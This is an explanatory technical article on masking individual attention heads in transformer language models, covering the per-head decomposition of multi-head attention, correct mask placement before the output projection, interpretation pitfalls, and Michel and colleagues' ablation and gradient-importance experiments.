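# Masking attention heads to test whether a neural network needs them

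## Attention heads and what removing one is meant to show

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. Each attention layer in a transformer contains attention heads, units that work in parallel to gather information from other positions in the text. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and large models have thousands. Head masking is an experiment on a trained model. A researcher multiplies one head's output by zero, changes nothing else, runs the model on test data and compares its score with the intact model's. If the score falls, the researcher infers that the trained model needed the head.

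In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) tried this on a translation model and on BERT, a language model they had adapted to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For most heads, removing that head alone hardly reduced performance. Researchers have since used the method to shrink models and to find out which parts of a model carry out a given task. Such a removal is called ablation, a term from surgery. Nineteenth-century physiologists destroyed parts of animals' brains and inferred each part's function from what the animal could no longer do. Researchers study neural networks in much the same way, but they can switch a head back on and repeat the experiment as often as needed.

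### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It starts with a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first transformer, which was designed for translation. It had a six-layer encoder to process the source sentence, a six-layer decoder to produce the translation, and vectors of 512 numbers. GPT-style language models keep only the decoder. Each of their layers has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides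 each result by the sum of them all, which gives a probability for every possible next token.

Neither part of a layer replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each position the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) writes its state after layer $\ell$ as

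$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} \sum_{c} \Delta h_c^{(\ell')}$$

where $h^{(0)}$ is the token's starting vector and each $\Delta h_c$ is the update from one head or one feed-forward network. Later layers have no other route to a head's output. Whatever an early head contributes to the final answer, it contributes through the vector it adds here.

Most current models apply layer normalisation before each part of a layer. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) introduced this method, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scaling. A common variant, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction. Because the divisor depends on the whole vector, removing one head's update also changes the scale at which later layers receive all the other updates.

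### Multi-head attention as a sum

At every position, a head multiplies the incoming vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score for how strongly the first should draw on the second. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole operation is

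$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key vector. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing so large that small changes in them barely affect the softmax and training stalls. The softmax turns each row of scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one, so the head's result at a position is a weighted average of value vectors. In "The keys that Anna lost were", a head at "were" could put most of its weight on "keys" and bring over the information that the subject is plural.

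Vaswani and colleagues ran eight heads in parallel, each with vectors of 64 numbers. They joined the eight results end to end, which gives 512 numbers again, and multiplied the joined vector by a matrix $W_O$, the output projection. Described like this, the heads seem to lose their separate identities, since every number that comes out of $W_O$ can depend on all eight. But the first 64 rows of $W_O$ only ever multiply the first head's numbers, the next 64 rows only the second head's, and so on. Elhage and colleagues therefore cut $W_O$ into one block per head. With $r_h$ for the result of head $h$ and $W_O^h$ for its block,

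$$[\,r_1, r_2, \dots, r_H\,]\,W_O = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h W_O^h$$

Both sides give the same result. Programmers prefer the left because one large multiplication runs faster than several small ones. The right side makes removing a single head well defined, because each term is the full-width vector that one head adds to the residual stream. Michel and colleagues multiply each term by a mask variable of 0 or 1. Setting one variable to 0 deletes that head's term and leaves the contributions of the other heads in the layer unchanged. Later heads and feed-forward networks, however, receive a changed residual stream and so compute different outputs.

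### Measures of performance

The ablation effect is how much performance worsens when a component is removed, so a positive effect means removal hurts performance. How large an effect a given number represents depends on how performance is measured.

The most basic measure is the loss that training minimises. For a language model, this is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over all tokens in a text. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If an ablation lowers the log-probability of the right answer by one nat, that answer's probability falls to about 37% of its former value; a drop of 0.1 nats cuts it by roughly a tenth. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of an even choice among 20 tokens.

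Accuracy is the share of test questions for which the model's top answer is correct. It is easy to understand but coarse, since it changes only when an ablation changes whether the top answer is correct. For that reason Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ranks the heads of GPT-2 small by log-probability. Work on translation mostly uses BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many runs of one to four words a translation shares with a human reference, with a penalty for translations that are too short. The intact translation model in Michel and colleagues' experiments scored 36.05. The first transformer beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by just over 2 points, which was a large advance, so a change of 0.05 after removing a head is very small.

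### What a drop in performance is evidence for

Michel and colleagues consider a head important if the model does significantly worse without it, and "redundant given the rest of the model" if the model does about as well. The qualification matters because another head, still intact, may supply the same information. Similarly, a drop in performance shows that this model, as trained, relied on the head, but a model trained without the head from the start might have done well. The result can also change with the text. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment by Guo and colleagues on Llama-2-7B, an open language model, in which zeroing a head that was dormant on Wikipedia articles left the loss there unchanged, while the effect of such an intervention could differ on text from the code-sharing site GitHub.

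Ablation mainly tests necessity, which is whether a behaviour fails without the component. Sufficiency is whether the component can produce the behaviour when the others are disabled. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish the two with a toy example in which a component C produces the right answer from the outputs of A and B.

- Suppose C needs both A and B. Disabling either one breaks the behaviour, so both are necessary. Repairing only A in a model where both are broken achieves nothing, so A is not sufficient.
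- Suppose C needs only one of them. Disabling A alone changes nothing, because B still works, and yet repairing A alone is enough to bring the behaviour back.

In the second case, a researcher who masks heads one at a time would conclude that neither A nor B matters, though masking both would destroy the behaviour.

A test of sufficiency has to keep the components in question and remove the rest. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a model trained on protein sequences, zeroes every component outside a proposed circuit, the subset of components that supposedly performs the task, and checks whether the behaviour survives. Some tests described as sufficiency tests are weaker. The one in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) replaces the outputs of selected heads while the rest of the model keeps running, and the paper states explicitly that success does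 not prove those heads could do the job alone.

Setting a head's output to zero removes both the part that varies with the input and whatever the head adds regardless of input. This is one reason some researchers use an average or a value from another input instead of zero. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which zeroes heads in reasoning models, accordingly treats a large drop in performance only as evidence of necessity under complete removal.

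Removing a head can show that a model needs it, but not what the head computes. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another open language model, to add or subtract clock times. Ablating five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the reference answer by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of prompt. Restoring the leading head's normal output at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage. If this head carried the instruction to add or subtract, copying its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should push the model towards adding. The copy did raise the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer, by 1.209 nats, but a control copy that involved no change of operation raised it by 1.338. The copy had moved broad context from the prompt, not the instruction.

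Huang ranks such evidence in five levels, from lowest to highest: correlation, information that can be read out of a component, an effect of intervening on the component, a contribution specific to one task, and an account of the mechanism. An ablation effect reaches the third level if it holds up on new data and exceeds the effect of removing randomly chosen heads.

### Why not just look at the attention weights?

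Attention weights are easy to plot, and a large weight shows that a head drew on a token. It doesn't show whether the model's answer depended on the information the head took from that token. Early work still often treated plots of these weights as explanations of what a model was doing, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) recount in their review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*.

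Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance (how strongly the output responds to a small change in the input), and that very different weights could give equivalent predictions. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the weights inside trained text classifiers and concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance. These results apply to transformers less directly than later citations suggest. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate was mostly about simple recurrent classifiers with a single attention mechanism, rather than models with hundreds of heads stacked in layers.

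In a transformer, a large attention weight does not always mean a large contribution to the head's output. That output is a sum of value vectors multiplied by their weights, so a large weight on a very short vector adds little. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector. This is more informative than the weight alone, but it is still only an observation, and the rest of the model may not use a long vector.

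In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) scored how evenly each head spread its attention in TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of numbers. Heads that concentrated on a few positions scored low. Two of the three heads in the first layer had the same low score, 0.22. On a simple arithmetic task, ablating one of them had about five times the largest effect that either of the other two heads had in any layer. Ablating the other low-scoring head in the first layer did almost nothing. This pair shows that concentrated attention does not imply importance, although two synthetic datasets are too few to establish how often this happens.

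Ablation adds experimental control. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses the "do" notation of causal inference, in which $f(x \mid \text{do}(f^c(x) = 0))$ is the model's output on input $x$ when the experimenter sets the output of component $c$ to zero. Since the experimenter changes nothing else about the run, the removal must have caused any change in the model's output, and the only doubt is about what that change means.

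### Causal masks and pruning

A head mask acts on the whole output of one attention head. It is unrelated to the causal mask, which is a permanent part of every GPT-style model. Such a model learns by predicting the next token, which would be pointless if it already had access to that token. Vaswani and colleagues therefore set the attention scores for all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives those positions a weight of exactly zero. The causal mask acts on particular pairs of positions inside every head, both during training and afterwards.

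Pruning is similar to masking, but it deletes the head's weight matrices. Masking keeps them, and in the usual set-up the model still computes the head's output before multiplying it by zero, so masking saves neither memory nor time. When Michel and colleagues pruned half of BERT's heads, the model's speed rose from 114 to 134 examples per second in batches of 16, but barely changed with one example at a time.

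The practice is much older than the transformer. Yann LeCun and colleagues in 1990, and Babak Hassibi and David Stork in 1993, deleted individual weights from small networks after estimating which deletions would raise the error least. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021), in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, sort the methods that followed into those that prune a trained model and those that prune during training. Someone pruning a model wants to know how many heads can be removed, so a head with no ablation effect can simply be dropped. The same result is much less conclusive for understanding the model because, as Huang notes, a head that can be removed without hurting performance may still have been doing something specific to the task.

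## Setting a head's mask to zero, step by step

A head mask adds one factor to each term of the sum over heads. Michel and colleagues write $\text{Att}_h(x)$ for the full-width vector that head $h$ adds to the residual stream on input $x$, which is $r_h W_O^h$ in the notation used above. The output of a masked attention layer is then

$$\text{MHAtt}(x) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \xi_h \, \text{Att}_h(x), \qquad \xi_h \in \{0,1\}$$

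When every mask variable $\xi_h$ is 1, the layer computes its ordinary output. Every layer has its own mask variables, so GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 144. The researcher fixes their values before a run, regardless of the input, so a masked head stays off for every text in the test set.

### The procedure

1. Run the intact model on the test texts and record its average score.
2. Set one mask variable to 0 at every position.
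3. Run the model on the same texts and record the score again.
4. Subtract the masked score from the intact score. The difference is the head's ablation effect.
5. Set the variable back to 1 and repeat with the next head, until every head in every layer has had its turn.

Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, used this loop on five open language models with between 128 and 1,152 heads. Each prompt contained a website's domain name and IP address, followed by a question that asked for one of the two. They scored the model by the log-probability of the first token of the correct answer, $y^*$, so the effect of head $h$ was

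$$\Delta(h) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log p(y^* \mid x) - \log p(y^* \mid x;\, r_h \leftarrow 0)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over prompts, and the arrow means that zeros replace the head's result. The loop was only a first screen. Further tests checked whether the heads mattered for this task in particular, and between one and nine heads per model remained.

For GPT-2 small, whose heads each produce 64 numbers per position, the loop looks like this in simplified Python:

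```
baseline = mean_log_prob(model, data)

for layer in range(12):
    for head in range(12):

        def mask(joined):            # texts x positions x 768
            joined = joined.clone()
            joined[:, :, 64*head : 64*(head+1)] = 0
            return joined

        hook = before_output_projection(model, layer, mask)
        effect[layer, head] = baseline - mean_log_prob(model, data)
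        hook.remove()
```

The function `mask` receives the joined results of all 12 heads, 768 numbers per position, and overwrites the 64 that belong to one head. A hook is a function that the software calls when a run reaches a given point in the model. Without the last line, hooks would stay active in layers the loop has already finished, so every run from the second layer on would mask more than one head.

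The loop takes 145 runs over the data, one for the intact model and one for each head. This takes little compute for a model of this size. Huang scored each head with a single batched run, and the whole analysis, including two tasks and several checks, took 199 seconds on one Apple M5 processor without a graphics card. The calculation has no random element, and a rerun gave exactly the same numbers, so the only statistical uncertainty comes from the choice of test texts.

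The computation required grows with the number of heads and the size of the model. Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120 heads and about 560 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, so the same loop over the same texts would take roughly 20,000 times as much computation. It is one of 17 models in which Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, masked heads. For the other 16, they scored individual heads with a gradient-based estimate that takes less computation, and used masking only to measure the effect of removing groups of heads. A simpler way to reduce computation is to store the residual stream from the intact run and start each masked run at the masked layer. This works because a head in layer 9, for example, cannot affect layers 1 to 8. In a 12-layer model, it avoids a little under half of the work.

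### Where the zero has to go

The code above places the zeros just before the output projection because $W_O$ mixes all 12 heads into every entry of the layer's output. Attaching the hook to the whole attention layer would be easier, but zeroing 64 of the 768 entries in its output would not mask a head. The mistake would not raise an error, since in GPT-2 the joined head results also have 768 entries.

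A layer with two heads and a residual stream of two numbers is enough to show the difference. Suppose head 1 outputs 2 and head 2 outputs −1, and the rows of $W_O$ are (1, 0.5) for head 1 and (0.5, 1) for head 2. The layer writes

$$2 \cdot (1,\ 0.5) + (-1) \cdot (0.5,\ 1) = (2,\ 1) + (-0.5,\ -1) = (1.5,\ 0)$$

Correctly masking head 1 removes (2, 1) from the layer's output and leaves (−0.5, −1). Zeroing the first entry of that output instead gives (0, 0), the same result as masking both heads.

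| | Aimed at head 1 | Aimed at head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero before the projection | (−0.5, −1) | (2, 1) |
| Zero after the projection | (0, 0) | (1.5, 0) |

The attempt on head 2 fails differently. The second entry of the output was already 0, so setting it to 0 changes nothing, and the researcher would record an ablation effect of zero for a head that contributed (−0.5, −1).

Huang found this error in existing code and measured how much it matters. The test used a copying task in which GPT-2 small reads four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Across the model's 144 heads, the effects measured with the misplaced mask and the correct mask had a correlation of only 0.057, so the misplaced mask was not even a rough version of the correct one. No head ranked in the top five by effect under both methods. The two methods disagreed by an average of 0.067 nats per head,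 more than the 0.029 nats by which removing a randomly chosen head worsened performance on a separate set of examples. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2 with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the top five again did not overlap.

This is roughly what the arithmetic predicts. Zeroing 64 output entries removes a small part of every head in the layer, so the result depends on which entries later layers use and hardly at all on which head the researcher meant to mask. The wrong version therefore measures the effect of removing those entries, not of removing a head. Huang compared the two placements on one task in two models from the same family, but the algebra is the same in any model with an output projection. Huang doesn't estimate how common the error is in published work.

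A changed score doesn't prove that the mask works, since the misplaced version changes scores too. Huang's code therefore runs three tests on a small GPT-2 configuration before any analysis starts:

- With the correct mask on, the chosen head's slice of the projection's input contains only zeros, and every other entry is the same as before.
- After the hook comes off, the model's output matches the original exactly.
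- With the misplaced mask on, the model's final scores change while the projection's input does not.

Another test is to check that, at the masked layer, the intact output minus the masked output equals $r_h W_O^h$, as the mask equation requires. In the example, (1.5, 0) minus (−0.5, −1) gives the correct value, (2, 1), while the misplaced mask gives (1.5, 0).

Pinier and colleagues use a different check. They mask heads in growing groups, following several rankings, and the score once every head is masked must be the same for all rankings. This would reveal a ranking that leaves out some heads, but not a mask applied in the wrong place, because zeroing every entry after the projection also gives the same result in any order.

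*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), which studies a model with 12 heads per layer, removes head $k$ by setting features $64(k-1)+1$ to $64k$ of the joined output to zero immediately before the projection. Its head numbers start at 1, but most code, including the loop above, starts at 0, so "head 3" in one paper can be "head 2" in another.

Pinier and colleagues find the width of each head's slice by dividing the width of the projection's actual input by the number of heads. Dividing the width of the residual stream instead can give the wrong answer, and Kadir and colleagues explicitly avoid assuming that it works. For example, if a model has a residual stream of 2,560 numbers and 32 heads that produce 128 numbers each, the joined output that enters the projection has 4,096 entries. Dividing 4,096 by 32 gives the correct width of 128. Dividing 2,560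 by 32 gives 80, and slices of 80 entries would cut across the boundaries between heads.

### Every position or only some

A head produces a result at every position in the text, and the usual mask removes all of these results. For example, the astronomy study zeroes its slice at all 585 input positions. To mask a head only at chosen positions $t$, one could give the mask variable a second index and set $\xi_{h,t}$ to 0 at those positions.

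Kadir and colleagues mask a head at every position, not just the last one, where the model's answer appears, because a head can also affect the answer by adding something to the residual stream at an earlier position, which a later layer then reads. Suppose an early head marks each token with the identity of the token before it, and a later head, working at the last position, uses those marks to find the number that follows "IP address:". Masking the early head only at the last position would leave all the useful marks in place and make the head look unimportant. Information only flows forward in a GPT-style model, so a mask at the last position tests only what the head adds there.

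This can still be what a researcher wants to know. When Kadir and colleagues copy a head's output from one prompt into another, they work at the last position because they are moving one particular vector, not trying to silence the head.

A researcher can also apply a partial mask by accident when the model generates text. Software usually stores the keys and values of tokens the model has already processed, to avoid recomputing them for each new token. If the researcher runs the prompt through the intact model and turns on the mask only when generation starts, later layers keep using stored keys and values that the head helped produce while the model processed the prompt.

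When a model works in several steps, each step of a masked run also has to use the masked model's own earlier choices. In *MJev-Spatial*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a model that locates a point in an image by choosing one of nine regions, looking at that region more closely and choosing again. When they masked a head, they used the masked model's choice to select the next part of the image. Using the intact model's choices would have hidden any damage that builds up from one step to the next.

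### Keeping the attention patterns of later layers

Once a head is off, later heads compute their queries, keys and values from a changed residual stream, so they may attend to different positions and collect different content from the positions they attend to. An ordinary ablation effect includes both changes without separating them.

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, describe a way to take out the change in where heads attend, which they call pattern-preserving ablation. It needs two runs on each text. During the intact run, the researcher records every attention weight of every head. During the masked run, all the other heads use these recorded weights instead of computing new ones. If $A_k$ stands for the attention weights of a later head $k$ and $V_k$ for its values, and a prime marks whatever the model computes from the changed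 residual stream, then the later head's result is

$$A'_k V'_k \ \text{ under full ablation}, \qquad A_k V'_k \ \text{ under pattern-preserving ablation}$$

The choice between full and pattern-preserving ablation should matter a great deal for the early head that marks each token with its predecessor. Under full ablation, the later head can no longer find the right number, and performance falls. Under pattern-preserving ablation, the later head still attends to the right number because the recorded attention weights already reflect the early head's output, so the effect could be close to zero. Ablating a head that supplies content, which later heads pass on through their values, would have an effect under both methods. A gap between the two effects therefore suggests that a head matters largely because it affects where other heads attend.

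Aoyama and Wilcox used the method to test whether certain heads make a model's word probabilities worse at predicting how long people take to read each word. Full and pattern-preserving ablation gave similar results, and the reported figures come from the pattern-preserving version. I wouldn't rely heavily on that agreement.

One of their five models had a single attention layer, so there were no later heads and the two versions were identical. A fit to reading times also may not depend much on one head affecting another. The two versions could give different results on a task like the IP address lookup.

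### Heads that share keys and values

In the original transformer, every head has its own query, key and value matrices. *PeekKV* (2026) notes that most open-weight models, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen, now use grouped-query attention. Several query heads then share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. In Llama 3.1-8B, each layer has 32 query heads and 8 key/value heads, so four query heads share each set (*QK-Wanda*, 2026).

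For masking, a head means a query head. Each of the 32 query heads still has its own queries, and therefore its own attention weights, result and block of $W_O$. The layer's output is still an exact sum of 32 vectors, so the mask equation applies unchanged.

Placing the zero further upstream, on a part that several heads share, causes problems. If four heads share one set of keys and values, zeroing the values sets the output of all four to zero. Zeroing the keys instead makes all their attention scores 0, which the softmax turns into equal weights, so the four heads still add the plain average of all the values they have access to. *QK-Wanda*, which deals with deleting individual weights, also has to account for this sharing, because deleting a query weight changes one head while deleting a key weight changes every head in the group.

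Zeroing a head's queries would make it average in this way even in a model without sharing. In both designs, it is safe to mask the head in the joined output, just before the projection.

### Whether to rescale the remaining heads

When one of 16 heads is masked, the mask equation does not scale up the other 15 to compensate. In the two-head example, masking head 1 leaves (−0.5, −1). Doubling head 2 to compensate would give (−1, −2), and any change in performance would then reflect both the loss of head 1 and the amplification of head 2.

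The question comes up more naturally when a model averages its heads instead of adding them. The model that Qin and colleagues studied scores each candidate answer by averaging the scores from 16 heads in its last attention layer. When they removed head $h$, they subtracted its share and went on dividing by 16:

$$z_{-h,i} = z_{\text{all},i} - \frac{s_{h,i}}{16}$$

Here $s_{h,i}$ is the head's score for candidate $i$, and $z_{\text{all},i}$ is the average with no head masked. Dividing by 15 would have raised each remaining head's weight by about 7%.

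The choice of divisor doesn't affect which candidate scores highest, because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number preserves their order. It does change the probabilities, because the softmax turns larger gaps between scores into more lopsided probabilities. This affected the part of Qin and colleagues' system that counts objects by keeping the image regions whose probability exceeds a fixed fraction of the highest. They warn that masking a single head can shift the scale of the scores on which this threshold depends. Their 16 heads gave the candidates almost the same relative scores and differed mainly in how large those scores were, so removing one head mostly just shrank the totals. No removal changed the result on any classification benchmark by more than 0.2 percentage points.

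Masking one head also changes the influence of the other heads, even when their masks are left alone, because layer normalisation rescales the remaining output. This rescaling is part of how the model works, and a researcher who wants to exclude it has to freeze the normalisation divisor at its value from the intact run.

### Bias terms that survive the mask

Some models, GPT-2 among them, add learned constants called biases inside the attention layer. One of these, $b_O$, comes in after the output projection and belongs to no head:

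$$\text{MHAtt}(x) = b_O + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \xi_h \, r_h W_O^h$$

No mask variable multiplies $b_O$, so a layer with all its heads masked still writes this constant to the residual stream. (The misplaced mask from earlier wipes out part of $b_O$ as well.)

Each head can also have a value bias $b_V^h$, which the model adds to the value vector of every token. A head's attention weights $\alpha_j$ add up to one, so the bias passes through the weighted average unchanged:

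$$r_h = \sum_j \alpha_j \,(v_j + b_V^h) = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j + b_V^h$$

The head therefore adds the constant $b_V^h W_O^h$ whatever the input. An ordinary mask removes this constant along with the rest of the head's output. But since the constant never varies, one can move it into $b_O$ without changing what the intact model computes. TransformerLens, a software library for studying the insides of transformers, has a function for this in its *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*. After the move, masking the head no longer removes the constant.

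Suppose that 0.5 of head 1's output of 2 in the worked example came from a value bias, and that the layer has no other biases. Masking the head in the original model leaves (−0.5, −1), as before. If the researcher moves the value bias into $b_O$ before masking, head 1 outputs 1.5 and $b_O$ becomes 0.5 · (1, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.25). The intact layer still writes (1.5, 0), but masking head 1 now leaves (0, −0.75). Two researchers could therefore correctly mask the same head of the same model and report different ablation effects because one of them had loaded the model with its biases rearranged.

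## Masking heads one at a time, in groups and in order of importance

Michel and colleagues applied the masking loop to two trained models. The first was the large version of the original transformer, which translates English into French. It has three kinds of attention, each with six layers of 16 heads, for a total of 288 heads. Encoder self-attention moves information within the source sentence, decoder self-attention moves it within the translation so far, and encoder-decoder attention moves it from the source sentence into the translation. The second model was BERT, with 12 layers of 12 heads, which they had adapted, using the MultiNLI dataset, to judge sentence pairs.

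### One head at a time

For the translation model, Michel and colleagues reported the effect of removing each of the 96 heads in encoder self-attention. They tested each change in BLEU with a bootstrap, redrawing the test sentences at random 1,000 times and checking how reliably the change kept its direction. Only eight of these removals changed BLEU significantly (p < 0.01). Four lowered it from 36.05 by at most 0.53 points, and the other four raised it by 0.15 to 0.24 points.

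If no head had any effect, 96 tests at this threshold would still give about one significant result on average. Eight is far too many for chance alone, so most of the effects are probably real, though the test can't show which one is likely a false positive. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here would require p below about 0.0001, but a bootstrap with 1,000 redraws can't measure a probability that small.

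For the other 88 heads, the test shows only that any effect was too small to detect on these sentences. Removing one of them, for instance, lowered BLEU by 0.19, which was not statistically significant. Losses too small to detect individually could still add up to a large one if many heads were removed together.

When heads are masked one at a time, the finding that a head is "redundant given the rest of the model" applies to that head alone, with the other 287 heads and all the feed-forward networks still in place and their weights frozen. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) distinguishes importance measured this way, with the other heads fixed, from importance measured while the other heads adapt, as they do in methods that learn which heads to mask.

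Even if a finished model works without a head, it may have needed that head during training. *Losing Heads in the Lottery* (2020) reports that removing heads before training makes translation models worse, but removing up to three-quarters of them early in training lowered a Turkish-to-English model's score by only 0.1 BLEU on average.

### Leaving one head in a layer

In a second experiment, Michel and colleagues masked all the heads in one layer except one and left the other layers intact. They tried keeping each head in turn and reported the best result. Choosing the best of 16 heads on the test set favours heads that happen to suit those sentences, so they also chose the head using one test set, newstest2013, and scored the model on another, newstest2014. The table gives the change in BLEU for the translation model, first with the same test set for choosing and scoring, then with separate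 ones.

| Layer | Encoder self-attention | Encoder-decoder attention | Decoder self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.31 / −1.96 | +0.24 / +0.02 | −0.03 / +0.03 |
| 2 | −0.16 / −0.57 | +0.06 / +0.09 | +0.12 / −0.13 |
| 3 | +0.12 / −0.45 | +0.05 / −0.42 | +0.18 / 0.00 |
| 4 | −0.15 / −0.30 | −0.24 / −0.60 | +0.17 / −0.31 |
| 5 | +0.02 / −0.32 | −1.55 / −2.75 | −0.04 / −0.66 |
| 6 | −0.36 / −0.67 | −13.56 / −18.89 | +0.24 / −0.03 |

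Most layers lose little performance when reduced to a single head. When the head was chosen and tested on the same data, nine of the translation model's 18 layers did better with one head than with all 16. When it was chosen and tested on separate data, only three did, and half of the layers showed no significant change. The two test sets differ in content, so choosing the head on the test data may not fully explain the drop from nine layers to three. In BERT, none of the 12 layers showed a significant change, and the largest drop was 0.96 percentage points of accuracy.

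The last encoder-decoder layer is the main exception. It is the last point where the decoder can draw on the source sentence, and no single head there can replace all 16. Encoder-decoder attention was also affected most when Michel and colleagues removed heads across all six of its layers. Removing more than 60% of its heads ruined the translations, whereas BLEU was still around 30 after removing 80% of the heads from either kind of self-attention.

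The figures above are for models with frozen weights. In *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020) masked randomly chosen heads in a smaller translation transformer and then trained the model further. With one random head left in every attention layer, including the last encoder-decoder layer, BLEU fell by only 1.62 points for English to Russian and 1.03 for English to German. Masking 60% of the heads lowered BLEU by at most 0.15 points. In BERT, masking half of the heads lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on average over four tasks.

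The figures after retraining are the relevant ones for someone who wants a smaller model. They are much weaker evidence of which heads the original model used, because retraining changes the surviving heads. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* points out that if these heads change a lot, they no longer correspond one to one with the original heads.

### The same heads on different texts

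A head could matter on one test set by accident, so Michel and colleagues repeated the single-head experiment on another kind of text. They compared news articles with Reddit comments for the translation model, and MultiNLI's main validation set with its out-of-domain one for BERT. In both cases, the effects of masking each head correlated above 0.5 between the two datasets, and the heads with the largest effects on one tended to have large effects on the other.

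Michel and colleagues suggest that the most important heads are "universally" important, but their evidence is too weak to support that word. At a correlation of 0.5, the effects of masking heads on one dataset account for only a quarter of the variation on the other. Noise probably explains part of the mismatch, since most of the effects are tiny. But both comparisons also change only the kind of text, so they don't show whether the same heads matter for other tasks.

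### Estimating every head's effect from one gradient

Measuring all 288 heads separately takes 289 runs over the data. Finding the best set of heads to remove would take far more, since there are $2^{288}$ ways to set the masks. To rank the heads with less computation, Michel and colleagues used a score based on the derivative of the loss with respect to each mask variable.

Suppose $\xi_h$ can take any value between 0 and 1, with all other mask variables at 1, and write $\mathcal{L}(x;\xi_h)$ for the loss on input $x$. Extending the slope at $\xi_h = 1$ in a straight line down to $\xi_h = 0$ gives

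$$\mathcal{L}(x;0) - \mathcal{L}(x;1) \approx -\left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|_{\xi_h=1}$$

The left side is the true cost of masking the head on this input. The gradient score is the average size of the estimate on the right:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\text{Att}_h(x)^{\top}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\, \text{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

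The second form follows from the chain rule, because $\xi_h$ multiplies the head's output. For a text with several positions, the product includes a term for each position. If a head outputs (2, 1) and the gradient of the loss with respect to that output is (0.1, −0.3), the product is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so masking the head is estimated to raise the loss by 0.1. One forward and one backward pass over the data give these gradients for all heads, so the calculation is no slower than ordinary training.

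The idea of using a mask to estimate a unit's importance dates from the late 1980s. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky multiplied the output of each unit in a small network by a coefficient. They used the derivative of the network's error with respect to that coefficient, evaluated at 1, to estimate how much the error would change if they removed the unit.

Michel and colleagues found that they had to take the absolute value before averaging, because positive and negative derivatives on different texts would otherwise cancel. In a well-trained model they would cancel almost completely. Multiplying a head's output by $\xi_h$ is the same as multiplying its block of the output projection, $W_O^h$, by $\xi_h$, and training has already adjusted that block to minimize the average loss. At such a minimum, the average derivative over the training data is zero for every head, whether or not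 the model needs that head.

Because the score uses an absolute value, it doesn't distinguish helpful heads from harmful ones. A head whose removal raises the loss by 0.1 on every text gets a score of 0.1, and so does a head whose removal lowers it by 0.1 on every text. The score is the expected size of the change in loss, in either direction, so it differs from an ablation effect even where the straight-line estimate is exact. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025), which calls the score a widely adopted criterion, describes it imprecisely as the expected increase in loss.

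### Where the gradient goes wrong

The estimate uses only the slope of the loss at $\xi_h = 1$, so it can be wrong if the loss curves as $\xi_h$ falls to 0. For example, a loss of $(1-\xi_h)^2$ is lowest at $\xi_h = 1$, where small changes to the head's contribution barely affect it. The derivative, $-2(1-\xi_h)$, is 0 there, so the head's gradient score is 0, even though masking the head raises the loss from 0 to 1.

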